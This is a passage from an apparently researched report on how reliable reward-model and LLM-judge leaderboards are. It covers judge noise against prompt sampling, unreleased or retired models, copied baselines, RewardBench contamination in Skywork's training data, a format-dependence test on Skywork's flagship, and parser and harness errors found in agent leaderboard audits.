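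Ten models make nine neighbouring pairs. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs were inseparable on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. Across all judges, the number of inseparable pairs ranged from two to seven.

He then removed one source of uncertainty at a time. When he fixed the prompts and varied only the judge's runs, three of Gemini's nine pairs on Arena-Hard were inseparable. When he averaged each judge verdict over the ten runs and varied only the prompts, six pairs were inseparable, the same number as with both sources together. Across the seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding judge noise to prompt sampling increased the number of inseparable pairs only once, by one pair.

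Judge noise alone can make three pairs of models indistinguishable, but it adds none to the total because independent errors combine as squares. Suppose two models each beat the baseline on 70% of prompts, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. At Gemini's flip rate, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 1.0 point from the judge and 1.8 from the choice of prompts. These combine to 2.1, rather than their sum of 2.8. To pass the 95% test, the gap would have to be about 2.9 points with a perfectly repeatable judge and 3.4 with the real one. Judge noise would change the result only for pairs whose gap lies in that narrow range.

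An earlier version of the paper averaged ten runs for each prompt before measuring judge noise, which made the noise look smaller than it would be on a leaderboard that runs the judge once. The revised version draws one run per prompt. With this change, the judge contributed more noise, but the total noise still depended mainly on the prompts.

This is good evidence that rerunning the judge can't settle most close rankings on these benchmarks. More prompts would help, because they reduce both kinds of error. The exact counts apply only to these ten models, since a set with larger differences in ability would have fewer adjacent models that can't be told apart.

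The same limit applies to scalar reward models. With 985 pairs and an accuracy of 76%, the standard error from the choice of pairs is 1.4 points. By comparison, the strong reward model's score varied by 1.1 points across batch sizes.

### Rewording compared with a judge's own noise

A judge that changes its verdict after someone rewords the instructions might also have changed it if the same prompt had been rerun. Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the two effects by subtracting each judge's agreement between identical prompts from its agreement between different wordings. A negative result means that rewording caused more disagreement than rerunning the same prompt.

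The average was negative on all four JudgeSense tasks: −0.181 for rating a summary's coherence, −0.057 for factuality, −0.045 for choosing the preferred response and −0.034 for relevance. After accounting for the similarity of judges from the same developer, only the coherence and factuality effects were clearly larger than the 0.02 that the researchers considered meaningful. Much of the coherence effect came from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. Reducing the ratings to "high" and "low" shrank the effect to −0.074.

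Subtracting agreement on reworded prompts from agreement on identical reruns can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on 63.0% of identical reruns and 62.8% of reworded prompts, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating on every identical rerun but on only 66.8% of reworded prompts, a difference of 33.2 points. DeepSeek's small difference doesn't show that it is stable, because its ratings changed so often on identical reruns that rewording could add little further disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

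The researchers also found that a judge's noise depends on how the test items are sent to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence ratings 99.8% of the time over a direct connection to the provider, but only 68.4% of the time through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty and didn't let the researchers set the temperature. A flip rate measured in one setup may therefore be far too low for the same judge in another.

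## When the model or its training data is not released

A rerun needs the model, and some leaderboard entries are for models that only their developers can run. Four different obstacles can keep an outsider from checking a score:

- The developer never released the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
- The provider of a hosted model has changed or retired it.
- The researchers behind a comparison copied a rival's score from another paper instead of running the rival themselves.
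- The developer released the weights but not the training data. Outsiders can recompute the score, but they can't check whether the model trained on the test items.

### Scores without weights

The main results table in *Skywork-Reward-V2* has dashes in the rows for several generative reward models, including DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and two Meta judges, J1 and EvalPlanner. According to a note, a dash means the model is unreleased.

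The dashes don't reliably show what is available today. Wang and colleagues ran RM-R1 for *RLBFF* in 2025. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promised a release of DeepSeek-GRM, and DeepSeek now offers two versions on its model card.

| Model | Developer's score | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 86.0% on RewardBench | Yes |
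| RM-R1 (32B, DeepSeek-distilled) | 90.9% on RewardBench | Yes |
| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3% on RewardBench | Unreleased, according to Skywork |
| EvalPlanner (Llama 3.3 70B) | 93.8% on RewardBench | Unreleased, according to Skywork |
| SFR-Judge-70B (Salesforce) | 92.7% on RewardBench | Unclear |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1% on RewardBench 2 | Not when Wang and colleagues tried |

*J4R* (2025), a paper on training judges, offers some supporting evidence that EvalPlanner could not be run. Its policy was to use official scores where they existed and otherwise run the judge, yet it gives only JudgeBench scores for EvalPlanner and leaves the other benchmarks blank. The JudgeBench scores work out to 86 correct pairs on knowledge, 55 on reasoning, 39 on maths and 18 on coding. The total, 198 of 350, matches the stated 56.6%, so the figures are at least consistent with each other, but this check can't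 reveal a bad parser or a fixed answer order.

J1's RewardBench score is also less reliable because of how the model was selected. *J1* states that its developers chose which version to keep by accuracy on RewardBench itself. The version that scores best on a test usually owes part of its lead to luck, and nobody can estimate how much without the other versions.

Salesforce's judges show how an unverified score can affect a ranking. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares leading RewardBench models and marks Salesforce's 70B and 12B judges with an asterisk because nobody had officially verified their results. The 70B judge's 92.7% placed it just above Skywork's 8B model at 92.5%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeat the 92.7% in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, but they trained the judge at Salesforce, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their paper links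 to a code repository, but Salesforce's announcement still listed the code as "coming soon" in August 2026.

Two LMUnit models hold first and second place in Skywork's list of the twelve best RewardBench 2 models from before its own release. When Wang and colleagues wanted to run them, the download pages were empty placeholders.

### Hosted models

Anyone with an account can run a hosted model, but only while the provider offers it. RewardBench 2's top twelve included claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 and gemini-2.5-flash-preview-04-17. The dates in these names identify the versions, but providers can still withdraw them, and they usually withdraw preview versions once a final one is out.

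Scores are even harder to reproduce when a model is named without its version date. Wang, Xu and colleagues list "GPT-4o" at 84.6% on RewardBench, while *Skywork-Reward* lists gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at 86.7%. The two-point difference could come from different versions of GPT-4o or from different prompts. The date also has to be correct to identify the version. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a score for "GPT-4o-2024-05-03", which is probably a misprint for GPT-4o-2024-05-13.

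JudgeBench can still test new judges after GPT-4o is retired, because Tan and colleagues saved the answers that GPT-4o wrote. However, nobody could then repeat GPT-4o's own run as a judge. Retiring a hosted judge affects Arena-Hard more, because the benchmark needs that judge every time someone adds a chat model.

Saved verdicts aren't always enough to recompute a score either. Arena-Hard has an optional adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, and its code estimates the adjustment from whatever verdicts are stored on the user's machine. Wang and colleagues ran the official script without generating anything new. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.1 instead of the leaderboard's 58.0, and QwQ-32B scored 35.6 instead of 43.5. Both fell by 7.9 points, so the gap between them was unchanged, but a comparison between a local score and a leaderboard score would be off by about eight points. The unadjusted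 scores were the same on every machine they tried.

### Copied baselines

Copying a published score saves money and is reasonable if the score came from the same test as the scores it is compared with. Often it didn't, and the details that would show the mismatch are not copied with the score.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* lists DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 88.5% on RewardBench. DeepSeek's model card gives 86.0% for a single run and 88.5% when the model grades each item 32 times and adds up the ratings. The copied scores on both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) also match the 32-rating results, but the RMB score matches the single run. The row therefore seems to mix single-run and 32-rating results under one name, and the table compares them with scalar reward models that score each answer once.

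There is a larger discrepancy in the PPE correctness scores of two hosted judges:

| Judge | Liu, Wang and colleagues | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | 69.2% |

The two papers report identical RewardBench and RMB scores for these judges. The most likely explanation for the ten-point gaps is a difference in prompts, since changing the prompt alone moved Claude 3.5's score by nine points in the PPE paper's tests. If a later paper copied the two judges' scores from the table with the lower scores instead of the other, its own judge would look ten points better by comparison.

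Copying published scores can also spread a doubtful one. In Skywork's RM-Bench table, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 gets 70.5% on the easy comparisons and 74.2% on the normal ones. It is the only one of 17 models that scores lower on easy comparisons than on normal ones, and the previous version of the same model got 89.0% on easy. The 70.5% may be correct, but it looks odd enough to check. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) repeats the row unchanged, although anyone can download the model and run it.

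Wang, Xu and colleagues handled a copied baseline more carefully. They used the published scores of another judge, FLAMe-24B, whose developers had tested it on samples of the larger benchmarks. They marked the scores that came from samples and excluded them when picking the best result. One excluded score, 81.1%, was higher than their own best judge's 78.6%.

### What released weights allow

Outsiders who have a model's weights can rerun it on existing benchmarks and test it on new ones. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues reran three public generative reward models on JudgeBench with the settings and prompts that the models' developers recommend. They also ran the models on PrincipleBench, which didn't exist when the models came out.

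| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything-8B-v1 | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-R1 (32B, DeepSeek-distilled) | 83.9% | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 84.9% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (scalar) | 70.7% | 66.9% | 87.5% |

All three beat the scalar model by at least 12 points on RM-Bench but lose to it on the other two benchmarks. A reader who had only the RM-Bench results would have chosen the wrong model for many purposes. With the weights, Wang and colleagues could also look for a cause. They scored RewardAnything separately for each answer order and found its position bias.

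Most scores in the RM-Bench column are copied. *RLBFF* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* both give 83.9% for RM-R1, but this doesn't mean that two groups reproduced the score. RewardAnything's developers reported 86.4%, but RM-Bench's maintainers noticed that this wasn't the average of the four subject scores, so the column gives a corrected figure.

Wang and colleagues had a stake in these results, because a score of 86.4% would have beaten their own best model's 86.2%. A competitor may also put less effort into getting a rival's model to run well. But the three models are public, so anyone, including their developers, can repeat the runs and dispute the results.

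### RewardBench prompts in Skywork's training data

Released weights don't reveal what a model was trained on. Skywork AI's reward models include one case where outsiders could search the training data and one where they couldn't.

In September 2024, Skywork published about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them. The larger model ranked first on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert (natolambert on GitHub) then found RewardBench prompts in the data and reported this on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

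Lambert traced the overlap to a Magpie dataset. The Magpie method gives a chat model a template with the user's message left blank, and the model writes a plausible request. Here the model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained it on some of the same prompts, which it then reproduced. He considered the contamination unintentional and wrote that he would never have expected it in a Magpie dataset.

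His script counted a match when a RewardBench prompt and a Skywork prompt shared at least seven words in a row. It found 673 matches, which break down as follows by RewardBench section:

| Section | Matches | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, maths (math-prm) | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Reasoning, code | 297 | 984 | 30% |
| Safety | 65 | 740 | 9% |
| Ordinary chat | 37 | 358 | 10% |
| Harder chat | 41 | 456 | 9% |

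These shares are upper limits because the script searched six parts of the Skywork data separately and counted a RewardBench prompt once for each part in which it found a match. The code matches are also less varied than they look, because there are 44 to 53 in each of six programming languages and the languages share the same set of problems.

Lambert published a cleaned dataset with all the matches removed and added a leaderboard flag for models known to have trained on the original. Skywork's own cleaned version, v0.2, removed matches only from the Magpie Ultra part. This cut the number of overlapping training prompts by about 92%, from 5,402 to 445, but the number of matching RewardBench prompts fell only from 673 to 460. So "decontaminated" in the name of a Skywork model means that most of the overlapping training prompts were removed, although most of the RewardBench prompts they matched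 still have a match in the training data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues retrained both models on v0.2, and scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8B model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the 27B model. Scores on Reasoning, the section with by far the most overlap, rose by 0.5 and 2.0 points. They also report nearly identical results after removing every match. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the retrained models should have scored lower.

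That result isn't very surprising, because the matches are between prompts, and a model that has seen a prompt with two other answers hasn't learned which of RewardBench's answers is labelled better. The retraining wasn't a perfect comparison, since Skywork ran it itself and used a validation set to decide when to stop. Still, there is no sign that this contamination raised the scores, and the evidence exists only because Skywork had published its data.

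Other public datasets had the same problem. The same script found 800 matches in Preference 700K, which was used to train many of the reward models on the leaderboard, and 381 in Nectar. None of the models trained on these two datasets would get a flag for the Skywork data.

Skywork also reported RewardBench scores of up to 96.8% for versions it had not released, but said it couldn't tell whether such scores reflected better reward signals or overfitting, where a model adapts to peculiarities of the test that don't carry over to other data.

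### The five-letter test

In 2025, Skywork released the weights of eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models but not the training data, which it had drawn from 40 million preference pairs. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang considered the results too good to be true. The best model, an 8B scalar reward model, had raised the record on RM-Bench from 86% to 96%. The paper averaged the JudgeBench scores incorrectly, but the model still did well on that benchmark, where Wang expected models that reason at length to have a large advantage.

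Zhilin Wang couldn't search the training data, so he tested the model indirectly. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers. The answers should still state the chosen letter once, so a model that judges their content should do about as well as before.

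| Skywork reward model | Original | Edited | Drop | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M (the flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 30% |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 60% |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 65% |

The last column, which isn't in the blog post, uses 50% as the chance level. By that measure, the two oldest models lost more than the flagship because their original scores were not far above chance. But their shares are very uncertain, since the standard error of a score on 154 items is about four points.

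The most informative comparison is between the top two rows, whose models share a base model and the same 26 million curated pairs. For the flagship, Skywork added pairs that its filters had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The flagship got nine more items right than the other model with the five-letter strings in place, but five fewer without them. Its net loss was 21 items, compared with seven for the other model. The difference of 14 has a standard error of at least five, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

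This is fairly good evidence that the flagship relied on the format of these items more than its sibling did, and that the extra training data was responsible. The 80.5% therefore overstates how well the flagship would judge the same answers in another format.

Zhilin Wang's test doesn't prove that Skywork trained on JudgeBench. The extra pairs may have included other multiple-choice questions with a similar instruction, which would teach the model to look for the repeated letter without showing it any test item. Reward models can also be sensitive to format for other reasons. *reWordBench* (2025), which rewrites RewardBench items without changing which answer is better, found that a different answer format for maths problems could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Every model in Wang's test lost about five points or more, so the edit itself may make the items somewhat harder. He tested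 only Skywork models, with one kind of edit. He called the design imperfect and the flagship only a possible case of gaming.

One of his supporting arguments is weaker than he presents it. He says that Llama 3.1 8B beat the newer Qwen3 8B by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after training on the same data, and suggests that the base model may have contributed to the contamination. But those gaps are between Qwen3 8B and the flagship, which trained on different data. The Llama model that trained on the same data as Qwen3 8B leads it by 10.2 and 6.7 points in Skywork's tables.

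The RewardBench 2 result is also evidence that leaked test items don't fully explain Skywork's scores. The benchmark came out in June 2025, about a month before the Skywork paper, and wasn't available when Skywork tracked its models' progress during training. The flagship model scored 86.5%, 4.4 points above the best earlier model on Skywork's list.

Zhilin Wang also has a stake in the outcome. He builds reward models at NVIDIA, and Skywork's paper reports beating one of them, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Two months after the blog post, *RLBFF*, of which he is the first author, announced first place on the JudgeBench leaderboard with 81.4%. Its results tables omit the Skywork V2 models, although he had measured the flagship at 82%, or two more pairs correct. This doesn't invalidate the five-letter test, which anyone can repeat with the public weights and test items.

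Skywork's own RLHF test doesn't show what was in the data, and two later studies by others don't settle whether the flagship's extra data contained test items. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reran a model it calls "Skywork-Reward-V2-8B" on 70% of each benchmark's items and got 97.6% on RewardBench, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench, so the released weights do produce high scores. However, three V2 models have about 8 billion parameters, and the RM-Bench and JudgeBench results look more like those of the flagship's Llama sibling than those of the flagship. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered RewardBench's chat items and found that changes in the style of the answers significantly affected both the Llama sibling and the Qwen3 model. The effects were mostly similar in size to those for Skywork's 2024 models with 8 billion parameters, so sensitivity to style was not new in V2.

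### Does openness cost a developer?

Zhilin Wang complains more broadly that developers have an incentive to keep their training data private. Publishing the data lets others search it for test items, as Lambert did. Test items are much less likely to be discovered if a developer publishes only weights, yet the leaderboard ranks both kinds of model by the same score. Wang thinks Lambert's flag makes this worse because it can apply only to models whose training data is known, so the easiest way to avoid it is to keep the data private.

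He compares the situation to the used-car market described in George Akerlof's 1970 paper. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. By analogy, developers who train honestly and show their work may give up if they keep losing to models that nobody can inspect. He proposes that leaderboards at least label each model as open-source (including the data), open-weight or closed.

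The two Skywork releases fit this account. The company published its data in 2024, was flagged, and withheld its data in 2025. But it may have had other reasons for doing so, such as the commercial value of a much larger dataset. Publishing in 2024 also seems to have helped Skywork's influence, even if it caused some embarrassment. By Skywork's count, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model or very similar training data, and DeepSeek used v0.2 to train DeepSeek-GRM.

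Leaderboards should still include closed models, because many people use hosted models as judges and need to know how they compare with the alternatives. Without closed models, the only reasoning model left in Skywork's JudgeBench table would be DeepSeek-R1, and readers wouldn't see that o3-mini (high) does about as well as the best scalar reward model. A hosted model is also easier to check than an unreleased one, because leaderboard maintainers can run it themselves while it is available. A score they measure on a dated version of a closed model is better evidence than a score a developer reports for weights nobody else has.

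Unreleased models have a weaker claim to a place on a leaderboard, since nobody outside can confirm even one run. Listing them can still be useful, because the score shows what a method is supposed to achieve and others can test it if the weights are released later, as DeepSeek-GRM's were. Until then, a leaderboard should at least mark them with an asterisk, like the one beside Salesforce's judges, and no model should rank first because of an unverified score.

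## How often rankings depend on these errors

Nobody knows what share of reward model and judge rankings depend on errors like these. Finding out would require rerunning every entry on a leaderboard, or a random sample, and comparing the new ranking with the published one. As of early December 2026, no such study of a reward model or judge benchmark appears to exist.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* comes closest to measuring how often rankings depend on these errors. It ran several judges on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench under a plan fixed in advance, and it released every prediction. But it included only one established reward model, chosen because it ranked highest on RewardBench 2 among open models of its type and size, so that model's results are weak evidence about the other entries.

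Even a small random sample could be useful. If 30 randomly chosen entries contained no errors, the error rate on that leaderboard would probably be below 10%. If three were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The rerun would need independently written code, because a parser that misreads a verdict will misread it again. It would also have to leave out unreleased and retired models, which outsiders are least able to check.

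### Why the known cases give no rate

A list of known errors leaves out how many entries someone checked and found correct. It also isn't a random sample, because people look for errors where a score seems odd or where they have something to gain. For example, a reviewer questioned JudgeSense because almost every judge had a perfect score, and a competitor recalculated Skywork's average. People may never notice a score that is three points too high but still plausible.

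Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on RewardBench 2 looks wrong and remains unexplained. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) reports that Pro ranked 23rd while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first, which surprised Wang. On maths, Flash scored 81.1% and Pro 53.4%, a gap far too large to be chance on 183 questions. If Pro had matched Flash on maths alone, its headline score would have risen by 4.6 points to 72.3%, the same as GPT-4.1's. Unreadable outputs on about a third of the maths items could produce such a gap, but so could a prompt that suited Pro badly. Wang doesn't identify the cause, so the score can't be counted as either an error or correct.

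Errors also cluster, because the entries on a leaderboard usually share a harness. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) found that 26 of the 30 entries on a safety leaderboard for robot-control models had been scored with a faulty revision of the code. A random sample from that leaderboard would suggest that most published scores are affected, even if other leaderboards use sound code. An estimate for the whole field would therefore need to sample leaderboards as well as entries.

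The top score on a leaderboard tends to be inflated, because the model that earned it is likely to have been lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this "winner's curse". They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to the full number of tasks, they estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval 2, uses a judge, but none of them tests reward models.

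Harness errors should have a similar effect. If some raise scores and others lower them, models with raised scores will tend to collect near the top. An audit of the top ten would then overestimate the error rate for the whole leaderboard, although it would be more relevant to someone choosing among those ten models.

### How far an error can move an entry

The 25 models in Malik and colleagues' main RewardBench 2 table score between 64.9% and 77.2%. The median gap between adjacent models is 0.45 points, and 21 of the 24 gaps are smaller than one point. These scores are from June 2025, and newer models have beaten the top score, but no more recent table covers as many models with the same code.

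To show the scale of the measured errors, the last column below gives the place that the leader of that table would have if it lost the same number of points:

| Cause and case | Shift | New place of the RewardBench 2 leader |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, largest range after RewardBench's fixes | 1.4 points | 5th (tied) |
| Wrong average, Skywork's best model on JudgeBench | 1.7 | 6th |
| Miscalculated average, RewardAnything on RM-Bench | 3.3 | 8th (tied) |
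| Wrong average, o3-mini (high) on JudgeBench | 5.3 | 14th |
| Correct verdict required in both orders, Qwen3-4B on RewardBench | 8.9 | 19th |
| Chosen answer first or last, RewardAnything on JudgeBench | 12.0 | 24th |
| Unreadable verdicts wrong or dropped, Phi-4-mini in *PRIMEAPE* | 15.3 | 25th |

Most of these shifts come from other benchmarks, and several are among the largest on record, so they can't be used to predict the effect of a typical error. But even the smallest shift in the table is about three times the median gap.

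The gaps on RM-Bench are wider. *Patterning in Practice* lists scores of 74.4% to 96.0% for the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Adding the three public generative reward models that *RLBFF* tested and the best of that paper's own models gives a list of twelve, with a median gap of 1.3 points between adjacent models. Correcting RewardAnything's average moved it from third to sixth on that list.

On JudgeBench, three leading scores from 2025 are from Skywork's flagship, the best *RLBFF* model and o3-mini (high), each two pairs ahead of the next. Newer hosted judges score much higher but are similarly close together. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are 0.8 points apart.

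### Gaps that were too small to begin with

An error can reverse two models whose order meant little in the first place, because the choice of test items already makes each score uncertain. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

| Benchmark | Example | Margin on one score | Gaps between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95% on 2,985 pairs | ±0.8 points | – |
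| RewardBench 2 | 77% on 1,865 prompts | ±2.2 | Median 0.45 |
| RM-Bench | 83% on 1,327 prompts | ±0.7 to ±2.0 | Median 1.3 |
| JudgeBench | 80% on 350 pairs | ±4.2 | About 0.6 among the three leaders |

The RewardBench figure weights every pair equally. Under the official section weights, it would be about 0.9 points. The RewardBench 2 figure accounts for the equal weighting of six categories of different sizes, and treats the ties score as an ordinary accuracy. For RM-Bench, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists 1,327 prompts, each with nine comparisons. The margin is 0.7 points if those comparisons are independent and 2.0 if a model gets all nine right or all nine wrong on every prompt.

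The top eight models on RewardBench 2 are within 1.9 points of each other, less than the margin of error on any one of their scores. Zhilin Wang calls JudgeBench's small size a drawback for the same reason.

These margins are too wide for comparing two models on the same test. The gap between their scores depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are *d* such items out of *n*, the margin on the gap is roughly 1.96 × √*d* / *n*.

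Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* that a reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 61.45% on JudgeBench and one with 8 billion scored 65.32%. These scores match 381 and 405 correct out of 620, so the test evidently combined JudgeBench's two sets of pairs. If the two results were independent, the 3.9-point gap would have a margin of error of 5.4 points, and the larger model's lead could be chance. But both models were tested on the same pairs, and if they differ on fewer than about 150 of the 620, the lead is statistically significant.

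Very small leads aren't significant even in a paired test. Suppose one model beats another by four pairs on JudgeBench and they agree on all the others. Four flips of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in eight. The lead has to be at least six pairs before the probability drops below 5%, and larger if the weaker model wins any of the pairs on which they differ. On 350 pairs, a lead of less than 1.7 points is therefore never significant by this test. This applies to all three of the leading scores from 2025.

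Calculating a paired margin requires the result for each item, which most papers don't publish. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is an exception. A Stanford page has item-level results for 188 entries on the benchmark, so outsiders could work out which of those entries the benchmark can separate.

None of these margins include harness errors, and adding more items doesn't shrink those errors. Small errors, such as those from batch size, mostly reorder models that the benchmark couldn't separate anyway. Errors of nine points or more can put a model ahead of others that are clearly better. In the table of shifts, only errors that affect judges and generative reward models are that large.

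### Audits of agent leaderboards

Researchers have audited leaderboards more thoroughly for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the audit closest in method to the missing study. In SWE-bench, coding agents try to fix real software problems, and each fix is tested. Yu and colleagues rechecked the saved fixes from two of its leaderboards, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, with additional tests and a better parser. They found 345 incorrect fixes that had passed. Correcting the scores changed the rank of 18 entries on Lite (40.9%) and 11 on Verified (24.4%). On Verified, the second-placed agent moved into a tie for first.

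Some of the errors came from weak tests, which are a fault in the benchmark, as a wrong label is. Others came from the original parser, which couldn't read test names that ran over two lines. For example, it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a comment, as the name of a test that every fix had to pass. Repairing the parser alone exposed 64 incorrect fixes on Lite and 79 on Verified.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined two other leaderboards using only their public files. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes a simulated airline help desk whose grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader ran on only 51% of its conversations, and HAL stored the rest as failures. The grader ran on 98% of the conversations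 of a rival agent built for this benchmark.

Liu then applied the benchmark's own rule to the saved conversations. On the 41 tasks that used the airline's database, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with the other agent. Among 27 runs of the two agents, 48 of the 351 pairs reversed order. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem and added a warning to the leaderboard, but the old scores are still there.

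The second leaderboard, τ²-bench, had announced a correction to the grading of its banking tasks. The correction reversed four of 136 orderings and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A separate bug in the regrading command lowered four other scores by 59 to 82 points without raising an error.

The same calculation is possible for two cases involving judges and reward models:

| Change | Entries | Orderings reversed |
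|---|---|---|
| HAL airline tasks, all conversations graded | 27 runs | 48 of 351 (14%) |
| τ²-bench banking tasks, corrected grading | 17 submissions | 4 of 136 (3%) |
| Skywork's JudgeBench table, official average | 16 models | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| *PRIMEAPE*, unreadable verdicts dropped | 12 judges | 3 of 66 (5%) |

The *PRIMEAPE* row compares two defensible rules, so it doesn't involve an error. All four rows show how much of a ranking changes when a particular problem or choice is present, but not how often such problems occur.

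The percentages for SWE-bench look much higher partly because they count entries whose rank changes rather than pairs of entries whose order reverses. If one model on a 17-entry leaderboard moves up four places, it reverses the order of four of the 136 pairs, or 3%, but changes the rank of five entries, or 29%. The 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the 3% on τ²-bench could therefore reflect a similar amount of reordering.

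A large change in scores does not always affect a ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing faulty tasks from five agent benchmarks raised the average score on each. If every model gained the same amount, the ranking would not change.

### The Rollout Cards survey

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, looked for a cause of such errors in the source code of 50 projects that calculate scores for benchmarks or training. None of the projects reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped failures without a visible count, while others turned them into ordinary scores or recorded them only in a log.

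The 50 projects don't include the code for RewardBench, RM-Bench or JudgeBench, and Masters and colleagues chose them by category, not at random. The finding is also about reporting, so a project that doesn't count its failures may have had very few, and its rankings may be correct.

The survey shows that software for judges treats unreadable verdicts in incompatible ways. FastChat, the code behind MT-Bench, records an unreadable rating as −1 and excludes it from the average. Promptfoo, a testing tool, scores it as zero. One grader in OpenAI's Evals library gives it the lowest score on the scale. Moving the same judge's outputs from one tool to another could therefore change the ranking, even if every other setting stayed the same.

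### Do the agent results apply to reward models and judges?

Liu argues that static benchmarks, where a model answers a question and a grader checks the answer once, are less exposed to these errors. In agent benchmarks, errors can go unnoticed in more places. The agent's behaviour can determine whether the grader runs, several layers of software may log the same call, and the grader's own actions can end up in the agent's record. Old results also remain on the leaderboard after the grading code changes.

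Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs under different published scoring rules, which isolates the effect of the scoring code. Scores changed by 0.6 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by 1.0 on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On τ-bench, where agents use tools to help customers, they changed by 16.9 points, and the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed. The benchmarks weren't a random sample, since each needed at least two published scoring rules.

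But static benchmarks can also produce badly wrong scores. The same paper cites LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another because the prompts and answer-extraction code differed. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of models that solve maths problems from images, traced a score of 6.9% entirely to a parser bug. The parser had penalized each model differently, and the order changed in nearly every pairwise comparison when a judge graded the answers instead. In both cases, code had to extract the answer from text. "Static" is therefore too broad a category, because it includes tests with free-form outputs that a parser can misread.

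Scalar reward models are among the least affected by these errors, because their scores need no parsing and barely depend on answer order. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, swapping the order changed 0.2% of the Skywork reward model's decisions. With correct settings and the official average, only about a point of numerical variation remains.

Judges and generative reward models fall between scalar reward models and agents. They have no database to change and no series of actions to replay, so some of the agent errors can't occur. But whether a judge gets a score still depends on its output. Marking a judge wrong because it ran out of tokens is much the same mistake as HAL's handling of the ungraded conversations. Judges' decisions can also change with the order of the answers, a problem agents don't have. Swapping the answers changed 21.9% of the decisions of Qwen3-8B, the smaller generative judge in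 *CLM-as-a-Judge*.

Only one of the rescoring tests by Masters and colleagues compared judges against fixed rules, and its result was also in the middle. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require web research, four ways of grading the same answers gave scores up to 4.2 points apart. The test covered a single benchmark, and its judges compared answers with a known solution, which is easier than choosing the better of two long responses.

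The risk is therefore probably highest on leaderboards that list judges alongside scalar reward models. Eight of the 25 models in Malik and colleagues' table are judges, and 164 of the 300 pairs of models include at least one judge. Errors in response order, prompts or parsing could affect how more than half of the pairs are ranked, even if every scalar score were right.

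## Which reporting rules would catch which error

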